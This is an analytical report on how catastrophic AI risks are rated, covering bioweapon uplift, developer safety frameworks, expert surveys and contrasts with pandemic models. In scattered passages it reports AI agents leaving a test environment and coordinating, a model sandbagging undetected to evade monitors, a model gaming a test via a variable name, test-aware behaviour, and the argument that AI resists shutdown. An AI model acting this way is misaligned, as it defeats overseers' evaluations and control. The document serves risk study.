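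Sceptics doubt that a lack of skill is what prevents attacks. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of CSET told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily make someone want to use them. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, said the first question about terrorism should be why there is so little of it.

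This is a good reason to think that *R* is tiny, but Righetti already assumes a tiny *R*, with about one biology PhD in three million trying in a given year. We also can't tell from the historical record whether that figure is right. Thirty years without an epidemic attack would be about 95% likely if the yearly chance of one were 0.16%, and still about 71% likely if it were 1.1%. The lack of attacks rules out the most alarming estimates, but it is weak evidence for or against a risk of the size in dispute.

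Guerra's view is somewhere between those of the two groups. She told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that AI's biological abilities are advancing very fast but that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed". On the published evidence, that seems about right for beginners. It is harder to judge for experts or well-funded groups, because the main laboratory trial didn't include them.

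### State programmes, toxins and local attacks

Biological threats vary more than the example of a lone attacker with a pandemic virus suggests. A state has scientists, secure buildings and large budgets, so it may gain little from a chatbot that explains basic methods and more from a tool that speeds up specialist research. A toxin, like the poison in hazard C, doesn't spread between people, so it falls outside a model of epidemics. A local attack may also be much easier to carry out than one that causes an epidemic.

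The best-known past attacks would not count in GovAI's model. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon. The cult also had more than five people working on weapons, so the model would exclude it even if it had caused an epidemic.

Righetti concedes that other threats need separate analysis, and gives two reasons for the choice. The first is scale. Most biological attacks by terrorists between 1970 and 2019 used agents that don't cause pandemics, and such attacks killed nine people in total. Local attacks would cause more than 1,000 expected deaths a year only if more than ten a year killed over 100 people each. Righetti makes an exception for a mass attack with anthrax, but thinks it would probably take a group with substantial resources.

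The second reason is that AI could make the most difference to people who can't succeed today. Lone attackers have budgets of perhaps $10,000 to $1 million, while the Soviet biological weapons programme cost an estimated $35 billion. Righetti suggests the result may therefore be a lower limit on the total biological risk from AI.

Both reasons justify studying the lone attacker, but the resulting estimate doesn't measure the whole problem. It is a lower limit only if the figures for the lone attacker aren't too high. A government that relied on this estimate alone could also spend too much on stopping amateurs, and might never ask whether AI is helping a hostile state or whether hospitals could treat the victims of a toxin.

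Tests of AI tools have a similar bias. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of developing a weapon is less well understood than the design and production of a pathogen, which most evaluations test. A model could score poorly in virology and still help someone plan a local attack with an agent they already had.

### Defences matched to the attacker

In August 2026, RAND published a strategy that deals with part of this objection. According to *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, Homeland Security News Wire's repost of RAND's summary, the researchers compared what different types of attacker can do at each stage before an attack. They propose nine measures to limit access to dangerous information and materials, detect signs of misuse, and deter people from trying.

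Different measures suit different attackers:

| | Individual with few resources | State or well-funded group |
|---|---|---|
| Likely weak point | Needs information or materials from others | Expects some benefit from the attack |
| Most suitable defence | Restrict access to information and materials | Make an attack more costly and less likely to achieve its aim |
| Why other defences may fail | May not weigh costs and benefits carefully | Can get round access controls |

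The last row's entry for individuals is an inference from how lone attackers behave rather than a finding of the RAND report. The rest follows the report's summary.

Layers help because an attacker has to get past all of them. If each of four independent layers stopped half of all attempts, about 6% would succeed. But real layers are not fully independent, since a group with enough money and skill to evade one can often evade others. For such a group, a fifth access control may add very little protection, and deterrence or early detection may add more.

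Pooling information could improve detection without any new tests. An AI company, a DNA supplier and an equipment seller might each receive one ambiguous request and see no reason to act. Someone who saw all three requests might recognise a pattern. According to Homeland Security News Wire, pooling this information would require a central sharing system, which no single organisation can provide.

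Axios reported that the strategy also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent. An attacker has less to gain from targeting a country that can identify an outbreak quickly and treat its victims. Spending on preparedness also helps against natural pandemics, so it can be worthwhile even if nobody attempts an attack.

Deterring a state also depends on detecting an attack promptly and finding out who carried it out, especially if the attack is covert. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported after a workshop that experts widely expect states and others to use biological weapons covertly. Epidemiologists can notice an outbreak within days and still not know whether it was natural, accidental or deliberate. A profile that rates only how quickly people notice a disease leaves out whether they can trace its source.

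RAND's strategy addresses the objection about states better than the one about toxins and local attacks. It focuses on events at least ten times as bad as COVID-19, a threshold of about 70 million deaths based on the confirmed count Guerra used in the RAND podcast. Sharing information and preparing hospitals would also help against smaller attacks, but a government that wanted to prevent those attacks would probably choose and rank its measures differently.

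Restricting access can also hinder scientists who use the same data and tools to find new medicines. Much of drug companies' data is already private, so Guerra is more concerned about open tools and data from universities. She proposes levels of access, so that legitimate scientists can still use the data most vulnerable to misuse. Such limits would work best for data that nobody has downloaded yet.

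## How developers and regulators rate AI systems

AI developers rarely rate their systems for spread, severity and detectability. Instead, most large developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. To set a threshold, a developer names a harm, traces a path from the model to that harm, chooses a test, picks a level and decides which safeguards to require at that level.

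Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, and the frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### From a harm to a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

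| Criterion | What it requires | Closest factor in a three-factor profile |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm | None, since this concerns likelihood |
| Measurable | OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for harm | None, since this concerns testing the model |
| Severe | At least one plausible scenario would cause severe harm | Severity, in total |
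| Net new | Nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | None |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly remedy it | Partly spread, because of the speed |

None of the criteria covers detectability, and the last one excludes some hidden harms. A harm that people feel at once, and so notice quickly, meets that criterion, but a hidden harm meets it only if nobody can remedy it.

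Three capabilities meet all five criteria: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI can leave out a very serious capability if it fails one criterion, much as the chemical test can leave out a very harmful substance. Nuclear weapons are on a separate list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. Self-replication is on that list too. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through its usage rules.

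The fixed comparison with 2021 can reveal gradual increases in risk that a comparison with the previous model could miss. Suppose that each of five successive models raises a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous task by 5 percentage points. The fifth model then adds 25 points compared with 2021 but only 5 compared with its predecessor, so a developer that used a moving baseline might never find that a threshold had been crossed.

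OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, for each tracked capability. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process with connected equipment and no human help. Both levels therefore depend partly on who is using the model.

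A model rated High needs safeguards against misuse before release and security controls against theft during development. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

### Choosing a test and a level

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a set score at which a model may have reached a threshold. It can then ask for slower checks, such as laboratory studies or expert reviews. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that the score measures capability rather than propensity. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because users may later find ways to get better results from the model.

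Choosing the score that indicates a dangerous capability is harder than running the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a 156-question test about laboratory procedures that went wrong. Twelve experts with PhDs took it, and OpenAI used the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as its indicator for the High threshold. Astra scored 48.4%. With so few experts, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of one or two people. The test also compares the model with experts, although the threshold concerns help for beginners. In the Active Site trial, beginners gained much less from AI than test scores suggested.

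OpenAI set its indicator scores for the Critical level through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls these scores preliminary and difficult to set. One test asks models to predict the effects of changes to a protein. Its indicator score is 0.60, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Astra scored 0.40, which would have counted as a warning if OpenAI had set the indicator at 0.35.

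Tests can also go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. OpenAI retired an earlier biology test partly because some interim versions of the model had used a variable name in the test software to infer how many answers were correct.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, bases its recommendation on all the evidence rather than on any single score. The company's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

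### The first model at the highest level

In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its model Astra had done well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity under the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), and it released the model two days later.

In expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also scored 100% on a public benchmark, but OpenAI gave that result less weight because the model might have recalled the flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently.

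OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. It then judged that those safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. In one set of tests designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Other systems check for harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

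The 2025 framework has no detailed standard for Critical safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI was therefore working out what a Critical model required at about the same time as it was preparing to release one. The company itself set the threshold, judged whether its model had crossed it, and decided whether its safeguards were good enough.

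At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this.

### Revisions at other developers

Anthropic's original policy set required safeguards for each level of capability. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is structured differently. Its main parts are industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, and risk reports with provisions for external review. Notes on the original safety levels are now in an appendix.

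GovAI's analysts thought that, on balance, it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. They added that whether the change does any good depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. The policy also changes often. Anthropic had published version 3.1 only in April, after readers pointed out unclear wording.

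Google DeepMind (2025) extended its framework that September to cover harmful manipulation and models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* five months earlier, but has since covered harmful manipulation in another document.

OpenAI has also proposed thresholds that all developers would share. Its *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) suggests basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. Detectability would therefore matter much more than it does in the current framework. But perplexity measures general ability, not any particular harm, so a developer would still have to work out what a more able model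 might do.

### How much harm counts as severe

OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a much lower threshold for harm. It covers risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The survey of 272 AI researchers that Axios cited used yet another definition.

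| Source of the definition | People harmed | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 killed | $1 billion |
| Survey of AI researchers | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion |

These definitions can't be ranked from loosest to strictest. An accident that killed 5,000 people would count as severe harm under the *Preparedness Framework* but fall far short of a catastrophe in the survey. A loss of $150 billion would be a catastrophe in the survey but might not reach OpenAI's "hundreds of billions". A report that a model poses no severe risk is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know which definition it uses.

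A lower bar for harm doesn't necessarily lead to a lower capability threshold. OpenAI's governance framework has three tiers for biological risk, and its descriptions of Tiers 2 and 3 match the High and Critical levels almost word for word. OpenAI apparently expects much the same abilities to matter whether the harm is 50 deaths or thousands. The definition of harm has more effect on which risks the company covers, since the governance framework includes harmful manipulation.

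### The EU code

Lawmakers have mostly let developers rate their own AI systems and regulated how they do it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes two such laws. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories have to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own rules. It is still unclear what counts as a violation, and developers that fear fines have a reason to keep their commitments vague.

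The EU code, published in 2025, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Unlike a capability threshold, it also requires developers to consider a model's propensities and the access and tools it has.

Suppose a company offers the same model as a chatbot that can only write text and as an agent that can also send email and make payments. The model may be equally capable in both, but a tendency to ignore instructions would do much more damage in the agent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* partly allows for this, since a major change in how people can use a model, such as releasing its weights, can trigger a new assessment.

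The code also lists features that help developers decide which other risks count as systemic. Chin (2025) summarises most of them in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*.

| Feature in the EU code | Closest factor in a three-factor profile |
|---|---|
| Significant impact | Severity, in total |
| Reach: the risk grows as more people use the model | Spread |
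| High velocity: the harm can happen fast | Spread, because of the speed |
| Compounding or cascading: one harm leads to others | Partly spread |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | None |
| Asymmetric impact: a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm | None |
| Specific to advanced capabilities | None |

Three of the seven features have no real counterpart among spread, severity and detectability. Irreversibility is the most familiar of them, because it is also a separate factor in the chemical test. Asymmetric impact covers the main worry about AI and biology, that a few people could do what once took a large organisation.

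None of the features corresponds to detectability. High velocity comes closest, because people have less time to notice a fast harm, but a slow harm can be just as hard to see. OpenAI's governance framework, which is also its public summary for the EU code, includes detectability under loss of control. One condition for Tier 2 is that a model can reliably evade detection across several kinds of test. A model reaches Tier 3 if monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI therefore treats stealth as an ability of the model, whereas a disease profile treats it as a trait of the hazard. OpenAI's approach covers a model that hides its actions but not a faulty update that nobody notices.

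### Seven dimensions instead of three

Chin argues that AI risks need a richer description than a list of categories. The paper classifies six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions. The risks are weapons of the types in the EU code, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict.

| Dimension | Question | Chin's answer for weapons |
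|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does someone mean to cause harm? | Yes |
| Competency | Does the harm come from the model's success or its failure? | Success |
| Entity | Do humans, AI systems or both cause it? | Humans |
| Polarity | Does it involve one agent or interactions among several? | One |
| Linearity | Is the causal path direct, or does it involve feedback and cascades? | Direct |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those directly involved or spill over to others? | Stays with those involved |
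| Order | Is it a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect? | Direct |

The best argument for the extra dimensions is that they point to different remedies. A developer can respond to deliberate misuse by checking who its customers are, but that wouldn't prevent accidents. For those, Chin recommends clearer accountability and studies of what caused past failures. Two AI systems could have the same scores for spread, severity and detectability but need different responses, because a criminal abuses one and the other makes mistakes.

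Chin also traces each risk from hazard to event to consequence. For weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A safety team can then look for a way to interrupt each step. The capabilities also help medical researchers, but they count as a hazard because they could lead to harm, much as a virus in a locked freezer could.

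Some of the classifications are doubtful. Chin defines an external effect as a cost to someone who takes no part in the activity that causes the risk. Most victims of a biological attack would fit that definition, yet the profile lists the harm as falling on those directly involved. An epidemic also involves feedback, since each case can cause more, but the profile lists the path as linear. These labels might suit a local poisoning better than a contagious disease.

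The dimensions allow 192 combinations of answers, but none shows whether an event would kill ten people or ten million, or how long it would take anyone to notice. The dimensions would work better alongside a three-factor profile than in place of one, though each extra dimension gives assessors another judgement to disagree about.

### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study in which researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked experts to judge AI risks directly. In late 2025, 272 experts from several countries rated 24 risks in a three-round Delphi study, a survey in which participants can revise their answers after seeing the group's answers.

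The experts spread points over five levels of severity for each risk, which gives more information than a single score. For example, one expert might put 12 of 100 points on a catastrophe and most of the rest on minor harm, while another puts all 100 on moderate harm. Their average severity could be similar, but only the first expert thinks a catastrophe is possible.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if current practice continues. In a scenario with practical efforts to reduce the risks, five were still above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance.

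These numbers are difficult to take literally. If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at 10% and the other six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 89%, and the experts may not believe it is anywhere near that high. The risks overlap, since an AI-assisted cyberattack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The economic threshold for a catastrophe is also fairly low, since Hurricane Katrina did enough damage to pass it. Some experts may also answer 10% to show that they take a risk seriously.

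The survey measures informed judgement about the future, not how often these harms have happened, what any particular model can do or whether a safeguard works. Agreement after three rounds is weaker evidence than 272 separate opinions, because participants can move towards the group without learning anything new. Nobody will be able to check the forecasts fully until 2030, and even then it may be unclear whether AI caused a particular disaster.

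The survey is more useful for showing what developers' frameworks omit. The five risks that the experts expected to do the most severe harm included competition between developers, the centralisation of power and false information. No test of a single model can measure competition between companies. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to these risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for dealing with them.

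### Capability as a proxy for risk

The main objection to capability thresholds is that capability is only a proxy for risk. Suppose two models are equally good at helping a beginner make a weapon. The developer of the first offers it only to 1,000 scientists whose identities it has checked, and monitors their requests. Anyone can download the second. Both would have the same capability rating, but the second is far more dangerous.

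Stelling and colleagues want developers to first state the greatest risk they will accept, as a probability and severity of harm, and then set capability levels and safeguards that keep the risk below that limit. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept.

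SaferAI based those scores on a demanding standard that it had helped to develop, and it rated what companies have written rather than what they do. But the frameworks leave a lot to judgement. Companies often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most companies also scored near zero for commitments to look for unknown risks. They mostly test for predefined harms, a weakness that lists of known pathogens share.

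Several developers also measure risk relative to their competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to show that this didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. Standards could still fall if each company stayed only slightly stricter than the least careful one.

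Those who defend using capability as a proxy for risk usually argue that developers can test it before any harm occurs. Estimating risk directly also requires estimating how many people would try to cause harm, which was the hardest figure to estimate in GovAI's model of bioterrorism. Developers can't wait for enough attacks to measure that number.

This reply is more convincing the more closely the test resembles the harm. It works well for cybersecurity, where Astra broke into real software under controlled conditions. It is less convincing in biology, because developers can't ethically test whether a model helps someone cause an epidemic, so they use questions and harmless experiments. The reply also depends on the model doing its best in the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade their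 monitors.

OpenAI has handled some of this uncertainty by sometimes treating a model as if it had reached a threshold when the company couldn't rule that out. According to its governance framework, some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has. In the virus-scoring scheme of Jones and colleagues, by contrast, missing data lowers the rating. OpenAI's approach is safer, but a High rating can mean either that a model has a proven dangerous ability or that testers couldn't rule one out. Better safeguards would help in the first case, but a better test may be all that's needed in the second.

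## Where AI departs from the pandemic model

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and professors who study pandemics. Meta's leaders did not sign.

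The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on AI risk compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war only in importance. It doesn't describe how AI would kill people, how fast it would happen or whether anyone would notice. Two risks can be equally important and still need different responses, as floods and house fires do. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, added that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that countries had cooperated to reduce nuclear risks. These lessons are about preparation, and would hold even if AI had nothing in common with a virus or a bomb.

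People still disagree even about how AI compares with pandemics in importance. In 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and a colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objected that the press had let the AI industry set the terms of the debate. Whether or not Hubinger's figure is right, it doesn't explain how AI would wipe out humanity.

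Saying that AI and pandemics cause harm by the same mechanism is a strong claim, because it implies that the same measurements and defences will work for both. The pandemic model rests on six assumptions: harm grows with the number of copies, the hazard's traits stay fairly stable, it doesn't plan, it can't recognise its assessor, immunity builds slowly, and nobody would miss the hazard if it disappeared. All six are questionable for AI, though the differences don't always make AI more dangerous.

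### One copy in a critical place

In an epidemic, each infection can directly kill only the person who has it, so those deaths can never exceed cases. The number of copies running doesn't limit the harm an AI system can do in this way. One copy of a model that controls a power grid for five million people may do more harm than ten thousand copies of a model that writes birthday cards.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how harm can spread without copying. A small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in a financial market, much as the failure of one power station can bring down others on the same grid. In the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part.

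In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a more reassuring lesson from the Flash Crash. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that an AI system does critical work only if somebody assigns it that work, and they expect organisations to require reliable performance on less important tasks first.

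The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress in AI, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the least cautious adopters will set the pace of adoption. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and adds that this mostly happened without their institutions' involvement. A system can therefore become critical without anyone deciding that it should.

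The two groups agree on the most extreme cases. In their November 2025 joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they oppose giving current AI systems autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. Assessors writing a threat profile therefore need to record what each system controls and what depends on it, as well as the number of copies.

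### Traits that change overnight

When the CDC rescored H7N9 influenza after a month, the virus was still much the same, but a developer can replace an AI model for every user overnight. In July 2025, the social network X released an untested update of its built-in AI, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. A threat profile written the day before would not have reflected the change. Giving a system new tools can change it just as much, even if the model stays the same.

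Viruses change too, as the Omicron variant showed. In one respect they are less stable than AI, because a virus mutates as it spreads, while a downloaded model file stays the same.

Viruses mutate by accident, and most mutations do little to help them spread. A new variant starts from a single infection, so laboratories may have weeks to notice it before it becomes common. AI developers change models on purpose, usually to make them more capable, and can deliver the new version to everyone at once. Successive Claude models less than a year apart differed greatly in Palisade's replication tests.

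An assessor can allow for changes in an AI system by rating a particular version with a particular set of tools, and repeating the assessment when either changes. That would have caught the Grok update if X had waited for the result. This approach wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because anyone can retrain the model without telling the assessor.

### A hazard that plans

Suppose a hazard can spread by ten equally good routes, and defenders block nine of them. A virus that takes routes at random loses 90% of its chances to spread, so its reproduction number falls from 3 to 0.3. An AI agent that finds the open route can use it for every attempt, so its reproduction number might stay close to 3.

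Why would an AI system look for the open route? Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual argument:

- People can't specify exactly what they want, so an AI system may end up with a slightly different goal.
- Whatever the goal is, the system is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and acquires resources.
- The system would therefore tend to resist people who tried to shut it down or change its goal.
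- If it were far more intelligent than people, it could also anticipate their countermeasures.

Any of these steps could fail, and the last one requires a superhuman strategist. But an agent doesn't have to be one to work around obstacles. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk describes the agents in the Hugging Face incident as coordinating with one another after they left a closed test environment to look for solutions to their test problems. A task and an obstacle were enough to produce this behavior, without any wish to harm people.

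Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, told Mounk that extinction by AI is a made-up risk that comes mainly from science fiction, and compared it to aliens landing. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more specifically that overzealous systems will be caught early. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would switch it off long before giving it more responsibility.

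Kaplan's answer concerns extinction, so it doesn't address how much damage a planning agent could do short of that. The paperclip example works well for faults that show up in minor tasks, but it is less convincing for a system that behaves well until it has more to gain from behaving badly. The AI Futures Project compares this problem to espionage, where an agency has to worry about the loyalty of its own staff as well as the strength of its passwords.

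Natural hazards can also respond to countermeasures. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, for example, but resistance becomes common only after the drug has killed the bacteria that lack it. An AI system that can plan can prepare before the countermeasure arrives. A fixed score for spread or detectability can't describe such a system, so assessors would need to rate it against each defence, much as Cox proposed for terrorists.

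### A hazard that recognises the test

Taking a throat swab doesn't make a virus behave better, but some AI models do behave differently when they suspect a test.

This undermines the usual statistics. If a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 test tasks, testers can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful acts is below about 0.3%. But suppose it recognises 80% of the tasks as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 200 provide evidence about real use, so the limit should be about 1.5%. Doubling the number of tests would halve both figures, but the true limit would still be five times the apparent one. Testers would have trouble correcting for this because they don't know which tests the model recognised.

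Tests can mislead even when an AI system doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Epic, a US health software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors' diagnoses. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as another engineering problem. They note that testers can examine a model's internal workings, and that better AI also helps people detect deception.

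The sepsis tool's failures could be discovered because hospitals could see which patients fell ill. Concealed misconduct is harder to correct this way, especially if models also become harder to monitor in use. In their joint essay in Asterisk, the two camps agree that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, meaning they act against people's intentions, often in ways that evaluations miss. They recommend treating every system as possibly misaligned and not giving it enough power to cause a catastrophe.

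### Patches, off switches and downloads

Software can be much easier to control than a disease. Health agencies cannot remove a virus from everyone who has it, and a population gains immunity through infection, which makes people ill, or through vaccines, which take time to develop and deliver. But a developer can correct a hosted model centrally or turn it off, as X did when it took Grok down within hours.

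A patch on a victim's computer works more like a vaccine. If a worm would otherwise spread from each infected machine to three others, the outbreak stops growing once more than two thirds of the vulnerable machines have the patch. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that society dealt with worms through measures such as better patching and more secure operating systems, rather than by restricting access to computers.

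Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They also concede that an attacker can use a new ability immediately, while a school or hospital may need a long time to improve its defences.

One reply is that defenders can still protect the victims. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, works whichever AI model the buyer consulted. This seems right for misuse that has to pass through a supplier. Such defenses help less when the attack is entirely digital and the victims haven't installed security patches, as with WannaCry.

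Being able to switch off an AI doesn't guarantee that it will stay off. X soon restored Grok, and according to the AI Futures Project, millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

### A hazard that people want to keep

Shutting down a useful AI system deprives people of its benefits, whereas eradicating smallpox had no such drawback. Suppose a hospital group's prescription checker prevents 30 deaths a month and a new fault causes 10. A severity score would count only the 10 deaths, but switching the checker off until engineers fix it would result in 20 more deaths a month overall. If the fault caused 40 deaths a month instead, the group should switch the checker off immediately.

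Restrictions can also prevent benefits that nobody has thought of yet. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and started a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later lifted many of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Like encryption, AI tools that find software flaws are useful to both attackers and defenders.

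Measures against a pandemic also restrict activities that people value, such as meetings, lessons and journeys, because these let the virus spread. But the virus itself is worthless, and health agencies would gladly eliminate it. Few people want to eliminate AI, so companies and users have reasons to resist a shutdown that they wouldn't have with a disease. An assessor should record a system's benefits separately, because subtracting them from its severity score would hide both amounts.

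### Harm without an outbreak

Unlike a pandemic, some harms from AI have no first case and no outbreak to stop. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative catastrophe builds up through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

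Kasirzadeh compares the second kind to climate change, in which minor emissions add up to a large total. The argument uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads to others, and feedback can make it larger. For example, governments might expand surveillance and respond to public resistance with still more surveillance. Past a certain threshold, a small additional shock can change the whole system.

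A society can become fragile without any single disruption looking alarming. Suppose it begins with 100 points of resilience, and each year disruptions remove 6 points and repairs restore 4. It could survive a 50-point shock at the start, but not after 30 years, when it would have only 40 points left. If repairs restored 6 points a year, its resilience would not decline.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an imagined world in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People might manage any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

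A three-factor profile is poorly suited to harm that builds up through many small disruptions. There are no cases from which to calculate a rate of spread, and each disruption is only modestly severe. Detectability is ambiguous, because newspapers may report every event while nobody notices the combined effect. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) add that harms such as mass unemployment and overdependence on AI don't require any single system to misbehave. Testing models one at a time would therefore not find these harms.

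The hypothesis is difficult to test. Kasirzadeh doesn't try to locate the critical thresholds, and a society that is losing resilience may look much like one that has had several bad years. It can also be hard to tell how much of the decline is due to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor share the concern about gradual harm but consider it unlikely to be existential. They also think Kasirzadeh's scenario relies too much on malicious actors such as cyberattackers, when companies pursuing ordinary profits could do a great deal of damage.

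### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, comparing it with electricity and the internet. They mean that people can remain in control of it and that its effects on the economy will take decades, not that it is unimportant. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Even a sudden advance in methods would have to pass through the two slower stages.

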